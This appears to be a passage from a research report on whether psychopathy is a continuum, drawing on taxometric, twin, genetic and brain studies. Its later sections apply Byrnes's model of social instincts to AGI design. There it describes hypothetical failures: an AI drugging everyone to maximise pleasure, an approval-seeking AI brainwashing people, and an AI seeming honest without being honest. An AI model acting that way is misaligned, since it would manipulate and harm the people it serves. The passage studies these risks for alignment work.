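Graupman and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be. They analysed the four facet scores of 1,438 jail inmates and preferred a model with four groups: prototypical psychopaths, callous and conning men, a moderate group, and general offenders with low scores on every facet. They compared models partly by the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against complexity and is lower for better models. A one-group model scored 16,378 when the facets were assumed to be uncorrelated and 15,214 when they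 were allowed to correlate, while the four-group model scored 15,003. Allowing the facets to correlate therefore achieved 85% of the improvement without dividing the inmates into groups. The four-group model still fit best, but skewed scores or scores bunched at the top of the scale could account for at least some of the remaining improvement.

The groups also changed when the researchers analysed only the 574 men who scored 27 or more. They now found three groups, which they called manipulative, explosive and antisocial-lifestyle. All 293 prototypical psychopaths from the first analysis were in this sample, but 127 were now in the explosive group, 114 in the antisocial-lifestyle group and 52 in the manipulative group. The callous and conning men mostly stayed together, and 135 of the 138 who remained in the sample joined the manipulative group. Rater agreement was also much lower in the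 restricted sample, especially for affective traits (.45, compared with .63 in the full sample), so some men's group may have depended on who rated them.

*Comparing latent profiles of psychopathy in the general population* (2025) reports that four profiles found among 446 American adults resemble those of male offenders. People in one profile, with high antisocial and lifestyle scores but less manipulation and callousness, planned less and sought more excitement than people in another, who were manipulative and callous but less antisocial. The resemblance to offenders could mean that the types are real and widespread, but it is at least as likely that the same few dimensions exist in both populations and the same method divides them in similar places. The profiles may still help clinicians choose treatments, even if they are not natural kinds.

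### Whether behaviour jumps at some score

A continuous cause can have an abrupt effect, as when steadily cooling water freezes. Caring slightly less about others may be enough to make someone commit a crime they would otherwise have just resisted. So psychopathy could be continuous even if violence or reoffending rose sharply above a certain level of it.

Guay and colleagues mention some indirect evidence against such a jump. Raymond Knight and Judith Sims-Knight found that the components of psychopathy predicted sexual coercion of women about equally well in criminal, non-criminal, juvenile and adult samples. Guay and colleagues infer that psychopathy contributes to rape gradually. The finding seems to be good evidence against a high threshold. If psychopathy mattered only above one, differences in psychopathy should predict very little among ordinary men, because hardly any of them would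 be above it. But equally good prediction in several groups doesn't show that the relationship is a straight line, and a threshold low enough to divide ordinary men could produce much the same result.

An ordinary correlation between psychopathy and reoffending can't show whether reoffending rises steadily with the psychopathy score or jumps at a cutoff. If scores followed a bell curve, and the 19% of prisoners who scored 30 or more all reoffended while nobody else did, the score would correlate with reoffending at about .69. A researcher who saw only that figure would probably assume that reoffending rose steadily with the score.

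A better test is to plot the reoffending rate at each score and check whether a curve with a jump fits better than a smooth one. Rating errors make even this difficult. The spread of scores and the agreement between raters that Guay and colleagues report imply that a single PCL-R rating is typically off by about three points. A man whose true score is 30 therefore has roughly a one in three chance of a rating below 27 or above 33. A sudden jump in reoffending at a true score of 30 would look like a slope several points wide, and researchers with a small sample could easily mistake it for a gradual increase.

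The answer affects how courts should use psychopathy scores. Guay and colleagues want lawyers to describe defendants as high on measures of psychopathy instead of calling them "psychopaths", so that juries don't see them as different in kind. *Crossing the Threshold*, a philosophical paper about mental disorder, describes a similar concern that diagnostic categories make patients seem permanently and essentially different from others. Guay and colleagues also suggest that tools for predicting violence might work better with the full PCL-R score than with a cutoff. Their advice about language follows fairly directly from the continuum, but their advice about prediction also depends on how risk changes with the score. If risk jumped at the cutoff, using the cutoff would lose little information.

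### Mixed models and networks that switch

*Kinds versus continua* (Borsboom, Rhemtulla and colleagues, 2016) argues that classes and continua are neither mutually exclusive nor the only possibilities. In a factor mixture model, for example, people belong to classes but also vary by degree within them. In a grade-of-membership model, one person can belong partly to several classes, such as 70% to one and 30% to another.

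Taxometric tests allow for some variation within classes, but if the members of a class differed greatly in severity, the correlations within it could hide its boundary. The clear results for the four PCL-R facets make this less likely for psychopathy as a whole, but those analyses didn't test every model that combines classes with continuous variation.

Borsboom and colleagues also discuss network models, in which symptoms cause one another instead of coming from one hidden trait. For instance, a hostile man may drive away his friends and become more hostile because he is lonely. If such links are weak, his hostility changes smoothly as his circumstances get worse, but if they are strong, it can suddenly move from one stable state to another.

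A simple model shows the difference. Let hostility range from −1 to 1, and let next month's level be tanh(w × this month's level + p), where p is the outside pressure and w is how strongly hostility reinforces itself. The tanh function is S-shaped and keeps the result between −1 and 1. The table shows where hostility settles as the pressure rises and then falls. The man with strong links starts in his calmer state.

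| Outside pressure | Weak links (w = 0.5) | Strong links (w = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.80 |
| 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| back to 0 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

The last small increase in pressure hardly affects the man with weak links, but it pushes the man with strong links from calm to extreme hostility. He stays hostile when the pressure returns to zero, and would calm down only if it fell below about −0.53. Both men follow the same equation. In Borsboom and colleagues' account, this is how a disorder can be continuous for some people and categorical for others.

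Bornstein (2019) goes further and argues that the network approach makes dimensional models untenable too, since it treats a disorder as a changing pattern of symptoms rather than an amount of some trait. That seems too strong for psychopathy. A network with weak links behaves much like a dimension, and sudden switches fit episodic conditions such as depression better than they fit psychopathy, which raters score from decades of behaviour.

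Still, most of the taxometric evidence could not reveal a sudden change within a person, because it comes from measuring each person once. Two hundred people measured in various states might form a smooth range even if each had reached their state suddenly. Borsboom and colleagues recommend following individuals over time and using experiments to see how they respond when something changes.

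## Why callousness comes in degrees

Nearly every recent taxometric study has found that psychopathic traits are continuous. If Paul Meehl was right that types come from one decisive cause and continua from many small ones, callousness should have many causes, few of them large. Twin and DNA studies mostly support this, although they could miss a large but very rare cause.

### Adding up fifty causes

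Suppose callousness has 50 independent causes. Some might be genes, and others experiences such as harsh parenting. Each cause is present in half the population and adds one point to the callousness score of anyone who has it.

The average score is then 25. Each cause has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the variance for all 50 is 12.5. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 3.5. Two-thirds of people score between 22 and 28, about 1.6% score 33 or more, and only one in 84,000 scores 40 or more. The scores have no gap, because someone who scores 33 has just one more cause than someone who scores 32.

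Suppose 2% of people also have a single cause that adds 15 points to their score. These people average 40, just over four standard deviations above the average for everyone else. In a population of 10,000, about 48 people score 34, 19 score 37 and 23 score 40, so the distribution has a second, very low hump. A typical measurement error of two points would flatten it.

If the extra cause changed scores by only five points, the two groups would be 1.4 standard deviations apart, and their combined scores would form a single hump even with perfect measurement. So scores can range smoothly even when one cause is five times as strong as any other.

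Inferring one large cause from a distinct class is also risky. Ruscio and Wang point out that classes can come from causes that accumulate, interact or pass a threshold. Suppose that anyone with at least 33 of the 50 small causes gets another 15 points, perhaps because a child that callous loses the friends who would have taught him to care. The 1.6% of people who reach the threshold now score 48 or more, and nobody scores between 33 and 47. This gap is much clearer than the one the rare cause produced, and no single cause is responsible for it. *What Can Be Learned from Taxometric Analyses* (2001) goes further, arguing that there is little reason to expect a class found by these methods to have a specific cause.

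For psychopathy, the inference is from a continuum to many causes, which is safer than the reverse. It still needs independent evidence, because measurement error and experience could make a distinct class look like a continuum.

### Twins of the most callous children

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If genes affect callousness, identical twins should be more alike in how callous they are. Researchers estimate *heritability*, the share of the differences among people that comes from genetic differences, by subtracting the correlation between fraternal twins from the correlation between identical twins and doubling the result. *Genetics of Callous-Unemotional Behavior in Children* (Viding, Price and colleagues, 2013) used teachers' ratings of British twins at ages 7, 9 and 12. The ratings correlated at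 .63 for identical twins and .31 for fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of .64.

This figure covers the whole range of scores, so callousness in the most callous children could still have a separate cause. Essi Viding and other colleagues had already looked for one in *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005). From 3,687 pairs of twins, they selected 612 children whose teachers rated them at least 1.3 standard deviations more callous than average, roughly the top tenth. They used DeFries–Fulker extremes analysis, which measures how far the scores of these children's twins fall back towards the average. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins*, which tabulates earlier results, gives their estimate as .67, very close to the figure for the whole range.

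In *Callous-Unemotional Traits and Anxiety in a Community Sample of 7-Year-Olds*, Humayun, Kahn and colleagues (2013) studied 627 highly callous children who were not unusually anxious. The scores below are in standard deviations above the average child.

| | Identical twins | Fraternal twins |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the highly callous children | 1.96 | 2.02 |
| Average score of their twins | 1.42 | 0.71 |
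| Twins' score as a share of the children's | .73 | .35 |

Doubling the difference between .73 and .35 gives .76, so genetic differences account for about three-quarters of the gap between these children and the average child.

The last row tests whether the extreme is continuous with the rest of the range. If callousness is a continuum with the same causes throughout, the twins of extreme scorers should fall back toward the average exactly as far as the correlation across the whole cohort predicts. Among all the seven-year-olds in this cohort, identical twins' scores correlated at .72 for boys and .67 for girls, and same-sex fraternal twins' scores at .32 for boys and .44 for girls. The twins of the most callous children scored almost exactly what those correlations predicted.

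A separate cause would usually leave a different pattern. If injuries at birth had made these children callous, most of their identical twins would have escaped injury and would score near the average. If a rare dominant gene were responsible, the identical twins would score about as high as the children themselves, while half of the fraternal twins would be very callous and the other half ordinary. But the test would not detect a very rare cause. A gene carried by one child in 200 could explain at most a twentieth of the children in the top tenth, which is too few to change the averages much.

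Other twin studies also find substantial heritability, though the estimates vary.

| Study | Children | Scores analysed | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* | 612 high scorers, UK | top tenth | .67 |
| Humayun and colleagues | 627 high scorers with lower anxiety, UK | top tenth | .75 |
| Humayun and colleagues | 119 high scorers with high anxiety, UK | top tenth | .66 |
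| Viding and colleagues | 2,886 pairs, UK | whole range | .64 |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | 1,196 twins, US | whole range | .51 |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | 13,486 twins, UK | whole range | .67 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the British figures come from one project, the Twins Early Development Study. The estimates for extreme scorers are also imprecise, with a confidence interval of .33 to .95 for the 119 anxious children. Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026) report the American figures in *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*. They recruited families in poorer neighbourhoods and used mothers' ratings. Their sample gives some independent support for the heritability of callousness, but they did not analyse extreme scorers separately.

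Viding's 2005 study is better known for finding that antisocial behaviour was more heritable among antisocial children who were highly callous (.81) than among those who were not (.30). This could mean that callous children form a biologically separate group, or that callousness is a continuous trait whose genetic causes also affect antisocial behaviour. The confidence intervals overlap (.50 to 1.12 and −.10 to .70), so the true difference may be much smaller.

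Callousness can also have different causes in different children. Researchers have long suspected that anxious, callous children became callous in response to abuse or neglect, and that callous children with little anxiety were mostly born that way. Humayun and colleagues found no clear difference in heritability between the two groups. Tomlinson and colleagues had more data and treated anxiety as a matter of degree. In both countries they studied, experiences that differ between twins mattered more for callousness as anxiety rose. In the British sample, genes also seemed to matter less as anxiety rose, but that trend reversed in one version of the model.

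The causes of a child's initial level of callousness may differ from the causes of later changes. Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, followed 8,958 pairs from the same British cohort between the ages of 7 and 16. Genes accounted for 76.5% of the differences in children's starting level but only 43.6% of the differences in how it developed. This would be hard to explain by a decisive cause that people are born with.

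### The search for a callousness gene

Twin studies can show that genes influence a trait, but not how many genes are involved. To investigate that, researchers run genome-wide association studies, which test hundreds of thousands of common DNA variants one at a time to see whether people who carry a variant score higher on the trait. Plomin, Haworth and Davis (2009), in *Common disorders are quantitative traits*, argued from early results of these studies that common disorders are generally the extremes of traits influenced by many genes of small effect.

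Callousness looks like another example. Viding and colleagues tested about 1.7 million variants in 2,930 children, and none was associated with callousness at the usual standard of significance. The study had a 77% chance of detecting a variant that explained 1.3% of the variance in callousness. The rare cause in the worked example explains 26% of the variance in scores, so the researchers would almost certainly have found a common variant with anything like that effect. In an earlier study, they compared children who were both callous and badly behaved with a control group and also found no gene of large effect.

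When there is no large cause, each of the 50 small causes in the example explains about 2% of the variance. Viding and colleagues thought that no common variant was likely to explain more than 1%, so the real causes are probably smaller and more numerous than in the example.

The first large genome-wide study of psychopathy itself, *The Genetic Architecture of Self-Reported Psychopathy in Adults* (Tubbs, Mallard and colleagues, September 2026), analysed questionnaires from up to 10,558 people. Common variants together explained 12% to 14% of the variance, but no single variant was significant, as one would expect if many variants each had a tiny effect. The sample included an unusually large number of people with mood disorders, so these percentages may not hold for the general population.

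Tubbs and colleagues also estimated how far the same genetic variants influence psychopathy and antisocial behaviour. The genetic correlation was .54, where 1 would mean complete overlap, although the confidence interval was wide (.21 to .81). Psychopathy and antisocial behaviour therefore seem to have partly different genetic causes. This matters because some of the taxometric studies that reported classes found them in measures of conduct, which isn't just a stand-in for callousness.

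**The main weakness in the genetic evidence is that common variants explain much less of the variation in callousness than twin studies attribute to genes.** Viding and colleagues made both estimates in the same children, by comparing twins and by checking whether unrelated children who shared slightly more of their DNA also had more similar ratings. The twin comparison gave 64% and the DNA comparison gave 7%. The 7% could easily be zero or as high as about 20%, but even 20% would leave a large gap. The gap was smaller for height (42% from DNA against 80% from twins) and for intelligence (35% against 46%).

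Rare variants could fill some of that gap, and some might have large effects. The analysis left out variants with a frequency below 1%, meaning those carried by fewer than about one person in 50. Viding and colleagues doubt that rare variants with large effects explain the gap, because they see no sign of strong selection against callousness. Such variants tend to matter most for traits that leave people with fewer children, since selection keeps harmful variants rare. Even schizophrenia, which does reduce fertility, depends largely on common variants. This argument is reasonable but indirect. Only whole-genome sequencing in very large samples could show whether a few callous people owe most of their callousness to one mutation.

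### From psychopaths to kidney donors

Genetic studies mostly concern people who care too little. Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, argues that the same range, which she calls the caring continuum, extends past the average person to people who care unusually much. Her main examples of such people are altruistic kidney donors, who give a kidney to a stranger.

The amygdala is central to her argument because it helps people recognise and react to fear. The two groups differ from the average person in opposite directions.

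| Measure | People high in psychopathy | Altruistic kidney donors |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the amygdala | often smaller, with inconsistent results | larger on the right side |
| Amygdala response to fearful faces | weaker | stronger |
| Sensitivity to fear in faces | lower | higher |
| Moral concern about harm | lower | higher |

According to *Psychopathy to Altruism*, the donors' right amygdala is larger even after adjusting for total brain size. They also respond less than other people to angry faces, so they aren't just more emotional about everything. *The neurodevelopmental precursors of altruistic behavior in infancy* describes the same contrast between donors' and psychopaths' reactions to fearful faces.

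In *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?*, Marsh suggests that fear in particular might matter because the amygdala helps to create an internal representation of fear, and somebody who can't form one will struggle to understand fear in others. A rival explanation is that the amygdala directs attention to the eyes, where fear is easiest to see. This has some support, because telling children with psychopathic traits to look at the eyes improves their recognition of fear. Marsh replies that psychopathy also impairs recognition of fear in voices and written statements, which doesn't depend on seeing anyone's eyes.

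Three separate classes of people could differ in the same order, so these average differences don't show a continuum. Evidence from within one group is more useful. In *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, donors cared more than others about preventing harm and helping people impartially, and they scored lower on psychopathy. Participants with higher psychopathy scores also cared less about harm, which is the graded relationship the theory requires.

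The brain evidence is weaker. Marsh's first imaging study of donors, published in 2014, compared 19 of them with 20 other people. A study that small is likely to detect a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or more, and it tends to overestimate the differences it detects. De Brito and colleagues report that results on brain volume in psychopathy, at the other end of the range, have often failed to replicate.

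*Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning* (Schultz, Balderston and colleagues, 2016) reported more amygdala activation in psychopaths while prisoners learned to associate a signal with something unpleasant. Learning to fear something is a different task from noticing that someone else is afraid, so this result and the earlier findings of an underactive amygdala may both be right. If so, describing psychopaths as having a generally underactive amygdala would be misleading.

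*Psychopathy and Pride* reports that people who behave antisocially are also somewhat more likely to behave heroically, which is odd if antisocial and helpful behaviour are opposite ends of one range. The paper suggests that this is because running into a burning building takes fearlessness, which some psychopaths have plenty of, while donating a kidney follows long deliberation and depends more on empathy. Concern for others could still be a continuum, but one can't measure it by counting good deeds, since some of them depend more on fearlessness.

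Damage to the amygdala provides a stricter test of whether it controls how much people care about others. The best-known patient, SM, lost her amygdala on both sides of the brain to a rare disease and feels almost no fear. If concern for others required an intact amygdala, she would be callous. However, *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* describes her as deeply concerned about others and says she once gave away her only winter coat. *The Amygdala and Politics*, on the other hand, reports that patients with damage to only one part, the basolateral amygdala, were less generous than healthy people. The location of the damage may matter, or the remaining parts may work badly without the missing one. These studies cover very few people, but SM's case makes it unlikely that callousness comes from the loss of this one structure.

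### How concern falls with social distance

The patients with basolateral damage showed what psychologists call steep *social discounting*, meaning that their generosity fell quickly as the other person became less close to them. To measure it, a researcher asks people to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from a best friend or relative at number 1 to a bare acquaintance at number 100. Participants then choose between money for themselves and money for the person at a given place on the list. Their choices usually fit a simple formula:

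v = V / (1 + kN)

V is the size of the benefit to the other person, N is that person's place on the list, and v is how much the benefit is worth to the participant. The constant k measures how steeply concern falls as N increases. The fraction 1 / (1 + kN) is a *concern weight*, which is how much someone else's gain or loss counts relative to one's own.

| Person's place on the list | Concern weight if k = .02 | Concern weight if k = .1 |
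|---|---|---|
| 1 | .98 | .91 |
| 10 | .83 | .50 |
| 50 | .50 | .17 |
| 100 | .33 | .09 |

Someone with k = .02 would give up as much as £50 so that the 50th person on the list could have £100, while someone with k = .1 would give up less than £17. Yet both would treat their closest friend almost as well as themselves, so a person can be quite callous towards strangers without seeming so to those closest to them.

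Marsh's group has found that kidney donors discount less steeply than other people. This fits the caring continuum but can't establish it, because the formula would place people on a continuous scale of k even if they belonged to two distinct groups. To test for groups, researchers would have to check whether the values of k bunched together, but the studies of donors and brain-damaged patients are much too small for that.

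The formula also keeps the concern weight slightly above zero, however large k becomes. Real people may well care nothing about some strangers, and a smooth curve fitted to their choices would tend to hide that indifference.

### When one injury changes a person

Damage to the front of the brain can make a considerate person behave badly almost at once. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the skull of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont whose employers had thought highly of him. He survived, but his doctor later described him as fitful, profane and inconsiderate, and the company would not give him his old job back. Few records survive, and Gage later held a steady job driving coaches in Chile, so he may have recovered more than the famous story suggests.

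Later cases are better documented. In 1985 the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man known as EVR, who had lost part of his frontal lobes, including the orbitofrontal cortex, when surgeons removed a tumour. He had been a successful accountant and a settled family man. After the operation he still scored well on intelligence tests, but he went bankrupt in a business venture, lost several jobs and divorced twice. Damasio and his colleagues later called this pattern acquired sociopathy.

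The name is somewhat misleading. EVR managed his life terribly, but he was not a predator. People who suffer this damage as adults become impulsive, tactless and quick to anger more often than they become cold and calculating, and they can usually still explain why an action is wrong. In these ways they resemble people high in disinhibition more than people high in meanness.

Damage in infancy seems to have worse effects than damage in adulthood. In 1999 Damasio's group described two young adults whose frontal lobes were damaged before they were 16 months old. Both had stolen and lied persistently while growing up, despite stable homes, and showed little guilt. Unlike patients injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems. They may never have learned to care about the rules, because they lacked the necessary circuits from infancy. Two people are not much evidence, though,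 and doctors are more likely to write up a striking case than a patient who turned out well.

Many people with frontal injuries never become antisocial, and the effects depend on where the damage is and how much tissue it destroys. A large group of patients might therefore show every degree of change. But each patient who changed did so because of one event, as if someone with a score of 25 in the worked example had suddenly gained 15 points. Such events may be too rare for a taxometric survey to detect. A fault in an AI's copied instincts might resemble either one of the 50 small causes or one of these injuries.

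## What could go wrong when social instincts are copied into an AI

A flawed copy of human social instincts might behave like a slightly callous person or like someone with a brain injury, depending on how those instincts work. Nobody knows this in detail, but Steven Byrnes has proposed a model specific enough that we can work out what should happen if each part is weakened or removed.

### How other people's feelings become rewarding

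*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) models the brain as two parts. One, which includes the cortex and the amygdala, learns from scratch during a person's life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs on circuits that genes specify. It contains the reward function, which gives a positive signal when a hungry person eats and a negative one when a person is in pain. Thoughts that come just before a positive signal become appealing, which is how people come to want things.

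Genes could make sugar rewarding because the tongue detects it directly, but it is harder to see how they could make a friend's happiness rewarding. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that the listener is stupid. The listener understands the remark through neurons that learned about Rita, politics and conversation over many years. The genes can't have specified which neurons those would be, yet the insult hurts at once, so something must connect the learned concepts to the innate reactions.

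Byrnes thinks the connection works in four steps:

1. Innate circuits respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. They switch on a signal that he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. (A conspecific is a member of the same species.)
2. Other circuits learn which thoughts tend to accompany the flag, so that it also comes on when someone merely thinks about a friend. A fear of spiders spreads in the same way, from seeing a spider to hearing that there is one behind you.
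3. A further circuit learns from a person's own experience which patterns of thought go with pleasure and displeasure. When the flag comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body. For a fraction of a second, this circuit responds to the feelings that the person associates with the friend.
4. If the flag is on and the friend seems to feel pleasure or displeasure, the brainstem issues a reward or a penalty. Its size depends on how alert or excited the person is, so a boss's mood matters more than a neighbour's. Its sign depends on whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy.

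A formula that simplifies Byrnes's diagrams, though he doesn't use it himself, is:

reward = apparent pleasure × arousal × friend-or-enemy setting

The reward is zero if the flag is off. Suppose someone seems to be suffering, with an apparent pleasure of −6, and arousal is 0.5. If the sufferer is a friend (+1), the reward is −3, which is unpleasant and gives the observer a reason to help. If the sufferer is an enemy (−1), the reward is +3, so the observer enjoys seeing it.

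Byrnes calls the reward that comes from a friend's pleasure or distress *Sympathy Reward*. The same circuit produces *Approval Reward* when the friend is thinking about you. Eye contact is the clearest case, because the circuit is triggered just as the other person's attention turns to you, so it responds to how that person feels about you. People therefore learn to want others to like and admire them. Later they get a weaker version of the same reward by imagining what their friends would think, which Byrnes believes is the origin of pride and of much of the rule-following people do in private.

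One circuit can produce both a drive to be liked and a drive for other people to be happy, in different amounts. Phoebe, an imaginary woman in Byrnes's post, hardly reacts to people across the room but reacts strongly when someone looks her in the eye. Her circuit is active mostly when other people are thinking about her, so she comes to care more about being liked than about whether other people are happy.

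All of this is a hypothesis. Byrnes is confident about the broad division of the brain, but he describes the specific social circuits as speculative and oversimplified at best, and he can't say exactly which neurons carry the flag. Some animal evidence fits the hypothesis, such as the finding that rats will release a trapped rat only if they are friendly towards it. Byrnes concedes that this doesn't require his circuit, since rats might just find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. Any conclusion that depends on the model, including most of those below about which faults are gradual, is no more certain than the model itself.

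### Three ingredients for an AI

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that somebody has built a powerful, ruthless, brain-like AGI and that the programmers have asked him what reward function to write instead. He identifies three ingredients.

1. The AI needs concepts that correspond to human emotions, with labels that the reward function can read. An AI that watches enough videos of people should form such concepts by itself, because they help it predict what people will do. Programmers would then have to find and label them. Alternatively, they could give the AI human-like emotions of its own and copy the brain's method of reading other people's.
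2. The AI has to use these concepts when it notices or thinks about people. Programmers could build detectors for faces and speech with existing techniques, and they could make paying attention to people rewarding in itself.
3. Those thoughts have to trigger Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Videos can supply the first but not the second, because the people in them aren't reacting to the AI. For Approval Reward, it would have to talk to live people who like or dislike what it does.

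Byrnes leans towards having programmers find and label the emotion concepts, but nobody has a complete account of human emotions for them to work from. For the other two ingredients, he can't think of any plausible method except imitating the brain. Programmers could decide whose approval the AI wanted, which would give them an advantage over parents, who can't choose which teenagers their children admire.

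Byrnes doesn't want to copy the spite that the friend-or-enemy setting also produces in people. Programmers could try to leave it out by fixing the setting at "friend", but this might damage the rest of the mechanism. If the AI recognises other people's emotions by using what it has learned from its own, removing an emotion could leave it unable to recognise that emotion in anyone else. Byrnes suggests that an AGI might need a very low level of spite, perhaps only during training, unless programmers find another way to supply the missing information.

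### Five ways to get the copy wrong

The table sorts possible faults by how they would affect the agent's motives. Byrnes discusses most of these effects, but classifying them as smooth or all-or-nothing is this report's inference from his model.

| Fault | Likely result | How the fault varies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward too weak | less concern for everyone | smoothly |
| Reward triggered by too few beings | ordinary concern for some people and none for others | all-or-nothing for each person, but smoothly in how many people are left out |
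| Feelings misidentified | hard work towards the wrong outcome | mostly smoothly, though a reversed label is all-or-nothing |
| One drive missing | ruthless pursuit of pleasure or of approval | all-or-nothing, though a drive can also be weak |
| Link absent | understanding of people without concern for them | all-or-nothing |

A weak reward is the fault that most resembles ordinary human callousness. Byrnes suspects that low arousal is the root cause of sociopathy. Because arousal multiplies the social rewards, low arousal would weaken both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward but leave other drives, such as hunger, at full strength. An AI with the same fault would have recognisable human motives in unusual proportions, and a slightly weaker reward would make it slightly less caring.

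Even here, small faults could together cause a large loss of reward. In the earlier example of 50 small causes of callousness, each cause added one point regardless of the others, but in Byrnes's circuit the parts multiply. If apparent pleasure, arousal and the friend setting each reach only 80% of their proper strength, the reward falls to 51%. If any of them is stuck at zero, there is no reward, however strong the others are.

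The second fault concerns the moral circle, philosophers' term for the set of beings whose welfare counts. Suppose an AI's person detector works for 99% of the world's roughly eight billion people. The AI cares nothing about the other 80 million, even though its average concern for people is only 1% too low. In the social discounting formula, by contrast, concern never reaches zero. A test that measured average concern, or that sampled only a few dozen people, would probably miss the problem.

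Humans leave people out in several ways. *Social drives 1* (2025), where Byrnes examines Sympathy Reward in detail, lists five:

- not paying attention to the person
- paying attention without really seeing them as a person
- seeing them as an enemy
- seeing them as unimportant
- believing that they are fine when they are not

These lapses are sometimes motivated. Sympathy Reward makes other people's suffering unpleasant, and people can escape that feeling by helping or by looking away. Byrnes thinks the puzzle is why they don't always look away. Part of his answer is Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to think of oneself as compassionate. If he's right, an AI with strong Sympathy Reward and weak Approval Reward might learn to avoid noticing suffering, and strengthening Sympathy Reward could make this worse.

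The moral circle can also be too wide. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that spends resources on the welfare of teddy bears. This would take resources away from other uses, even if it sounds harmless compared with indifference to people.

An AI that misidentifies feelings may care a great deal about people and still treat them badly. People make a milder version of this mistake when they love parties and keep dragging a shy friend to them. In an AI, the label that programmers meant for happiness might partly track smiling. This fault comes in degrees, because the label can be slightly or very inaccurate. In ordinary life the error might hardly matter, because happy people smile more. It would matter much more if the AI found a way to produce smiles without happiness.

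Programmers can't fix this just by correcting the labels as they go. Byrnes argues that if they keep updating the AI's reactions from some source of labels, the AI will eventually meet or create situations in which those labels no longer match what the programmers intended. If they stop, he says, the AI will keep learning about the world, and its old reactions will gradually stop meaning what they used to. He has no solution, although he points out that human values have the same problem.

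A reversed sign would be a more drastic mislabelling. If the label for pleasure were attached to distress, the AI would want people to suffer. Byrnes thinks the friend-or-enemy setting in people also varies continuously but that its effects change in kind at zero, where concern for someone's welfare turns into a wish to see them hurt. Fixing an AI's setting at "friend" would prevent this reversal, but it wouldn't help if the emotion labels were swapped.

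If an AI lacked one whole drive, the result would depend on which one was missing. Byrnes expects an AI with only Sympathy Reward to maximise pleasure by any available means, such as strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. An AI with only Approval Reward might become a superhuman status-seeker that wanted human admiration above all. It could brainwash people into admiring it, then alter their brains so that they could admire it even more. Approval Reward also produces pride in being honest or helpful, which might prevent this, but Byrnes doubts that such pride would come first. An AI can learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because people react to how it comes across.

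This fault could arise even if the source code were complete. A developer who installed the whole circuit correctly but trained the AI only on videos would give it Sympathy Reward without Approval Reward.

If an AI lacked the link between understanding and reward, it could know exactly how people felt and have no reason to care. Byrnes expects an AGI to lack this link by default. Understanding and concern do seem to be separable. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) made a language model more callous without damaging its cognitive empathy.

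Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, argued in 2023 that empathy doesn't need a dedicated mechanism. A brain that has learned to predict its own rewards will tend to apply those predictions to similar situations, including someone else's pain. If so, an AI without a designed link might still acquire some concern for others. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that brains readily attach different feelings to similar things, such as tofu and feta. "My stomach hurts" and "his stomach hurts" are also different situations, and only the first reliably comes with pain. An agent that keeps learning should learn this difference and lose its accidental sympathy, unless the reward function keeps reinforcing it. Byrnes's argument seems stronger for an AI that learns throughout its life. Millidge could still be right about early training, in which case the missing link would be harder to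 notice because the AI would seem to care at first.

### Dials and switches

Byrnes has also suggested, in a comment on Cameron Berg's *Computational signatures of psychopathy* (19 December 2022), that psychopathy comes from unusual settings of ordinary parts. Berg, an AI alignment researcher, wanted to identify the mental processes behind psychopathy so that engineers could avoid building them into an AGI. He thought that much of psychopaths' coldness and manipulation came from taking other people's perspectives less automatically, and that much of their antisocial conduct came from being worse at learning to avoid actions that lead to punishment.

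Berg's evidence for the first came from an experiment by Drayton and colleagues with 106 male prisoners. Each man saw some dots and a cartoon figure that could see either all of them or only some. He then had to say how many dots he or the figure could see. Most people answer more slowly about their own view when the figure sees a different number, even though its view is irrelevant. The higher a man's PCL-R score, the less the figure's view slowed him down. But when the men had to report the figure's view, their own view interfered just as much for those with high scores as for the others.

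Berg compared this to a switch that changes perspective-taking from automatic to manual. Byrnes objected to the words "deficits" and "impairments". He pointed out that someone who doesn't enjoy scary films has nothing wrong with their brain. Everyone's brain might have an analog dial for this, and that person's might just be at an unusual setting. Similarly, psychopaths might differ from other people in how rewarding or unpleasant they find various things. Most people might get into the habit of thinking about other minds because it feels good, and psychopaths might never form the habit because they don't find it rewarding. Byrnes said he wasn't claiming this confidently.

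The effect in the experiment shrank as scores rose, which fits a mechanism that varies by degree better than one that is either on or off. The taxometric studies also fit a mechanism that varies by degree. But neither the experiment nor these studies identify the mechanism, and many small faults in different places would also produce a smooth range. The comment is best read as a plausible explanation for the continuum, not as further evidence for it.

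Byrnes has since made the idea part of his research plans. He hopes to explain differences in human personality by the strengths of innate drives, then use the results to choose settings for an AGI. If he succeeds, engineers would know much more about what happens when a drive is set at the wrong strength. They would still have to make sure that the AI wasn't missing any of the drives.

### Too little sympathy and too much

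In his 2026 notes, Byrnes argues against making Sympathy Reward as strong as possible to prevent callousness. He imagines a debate in which a pessimist fears that an AI's desire for human pleasure will eventually overwhelm its respect for people's wishes. An optimist replies that Sympathy Reward does nothing if it is nearly zero, but if it is arbitrarily strong, it outweighs everything else and the AI ruthlessly maximises pleasure. The optimist concludes that there should be a range between these limits in which it does something useful without taking over.

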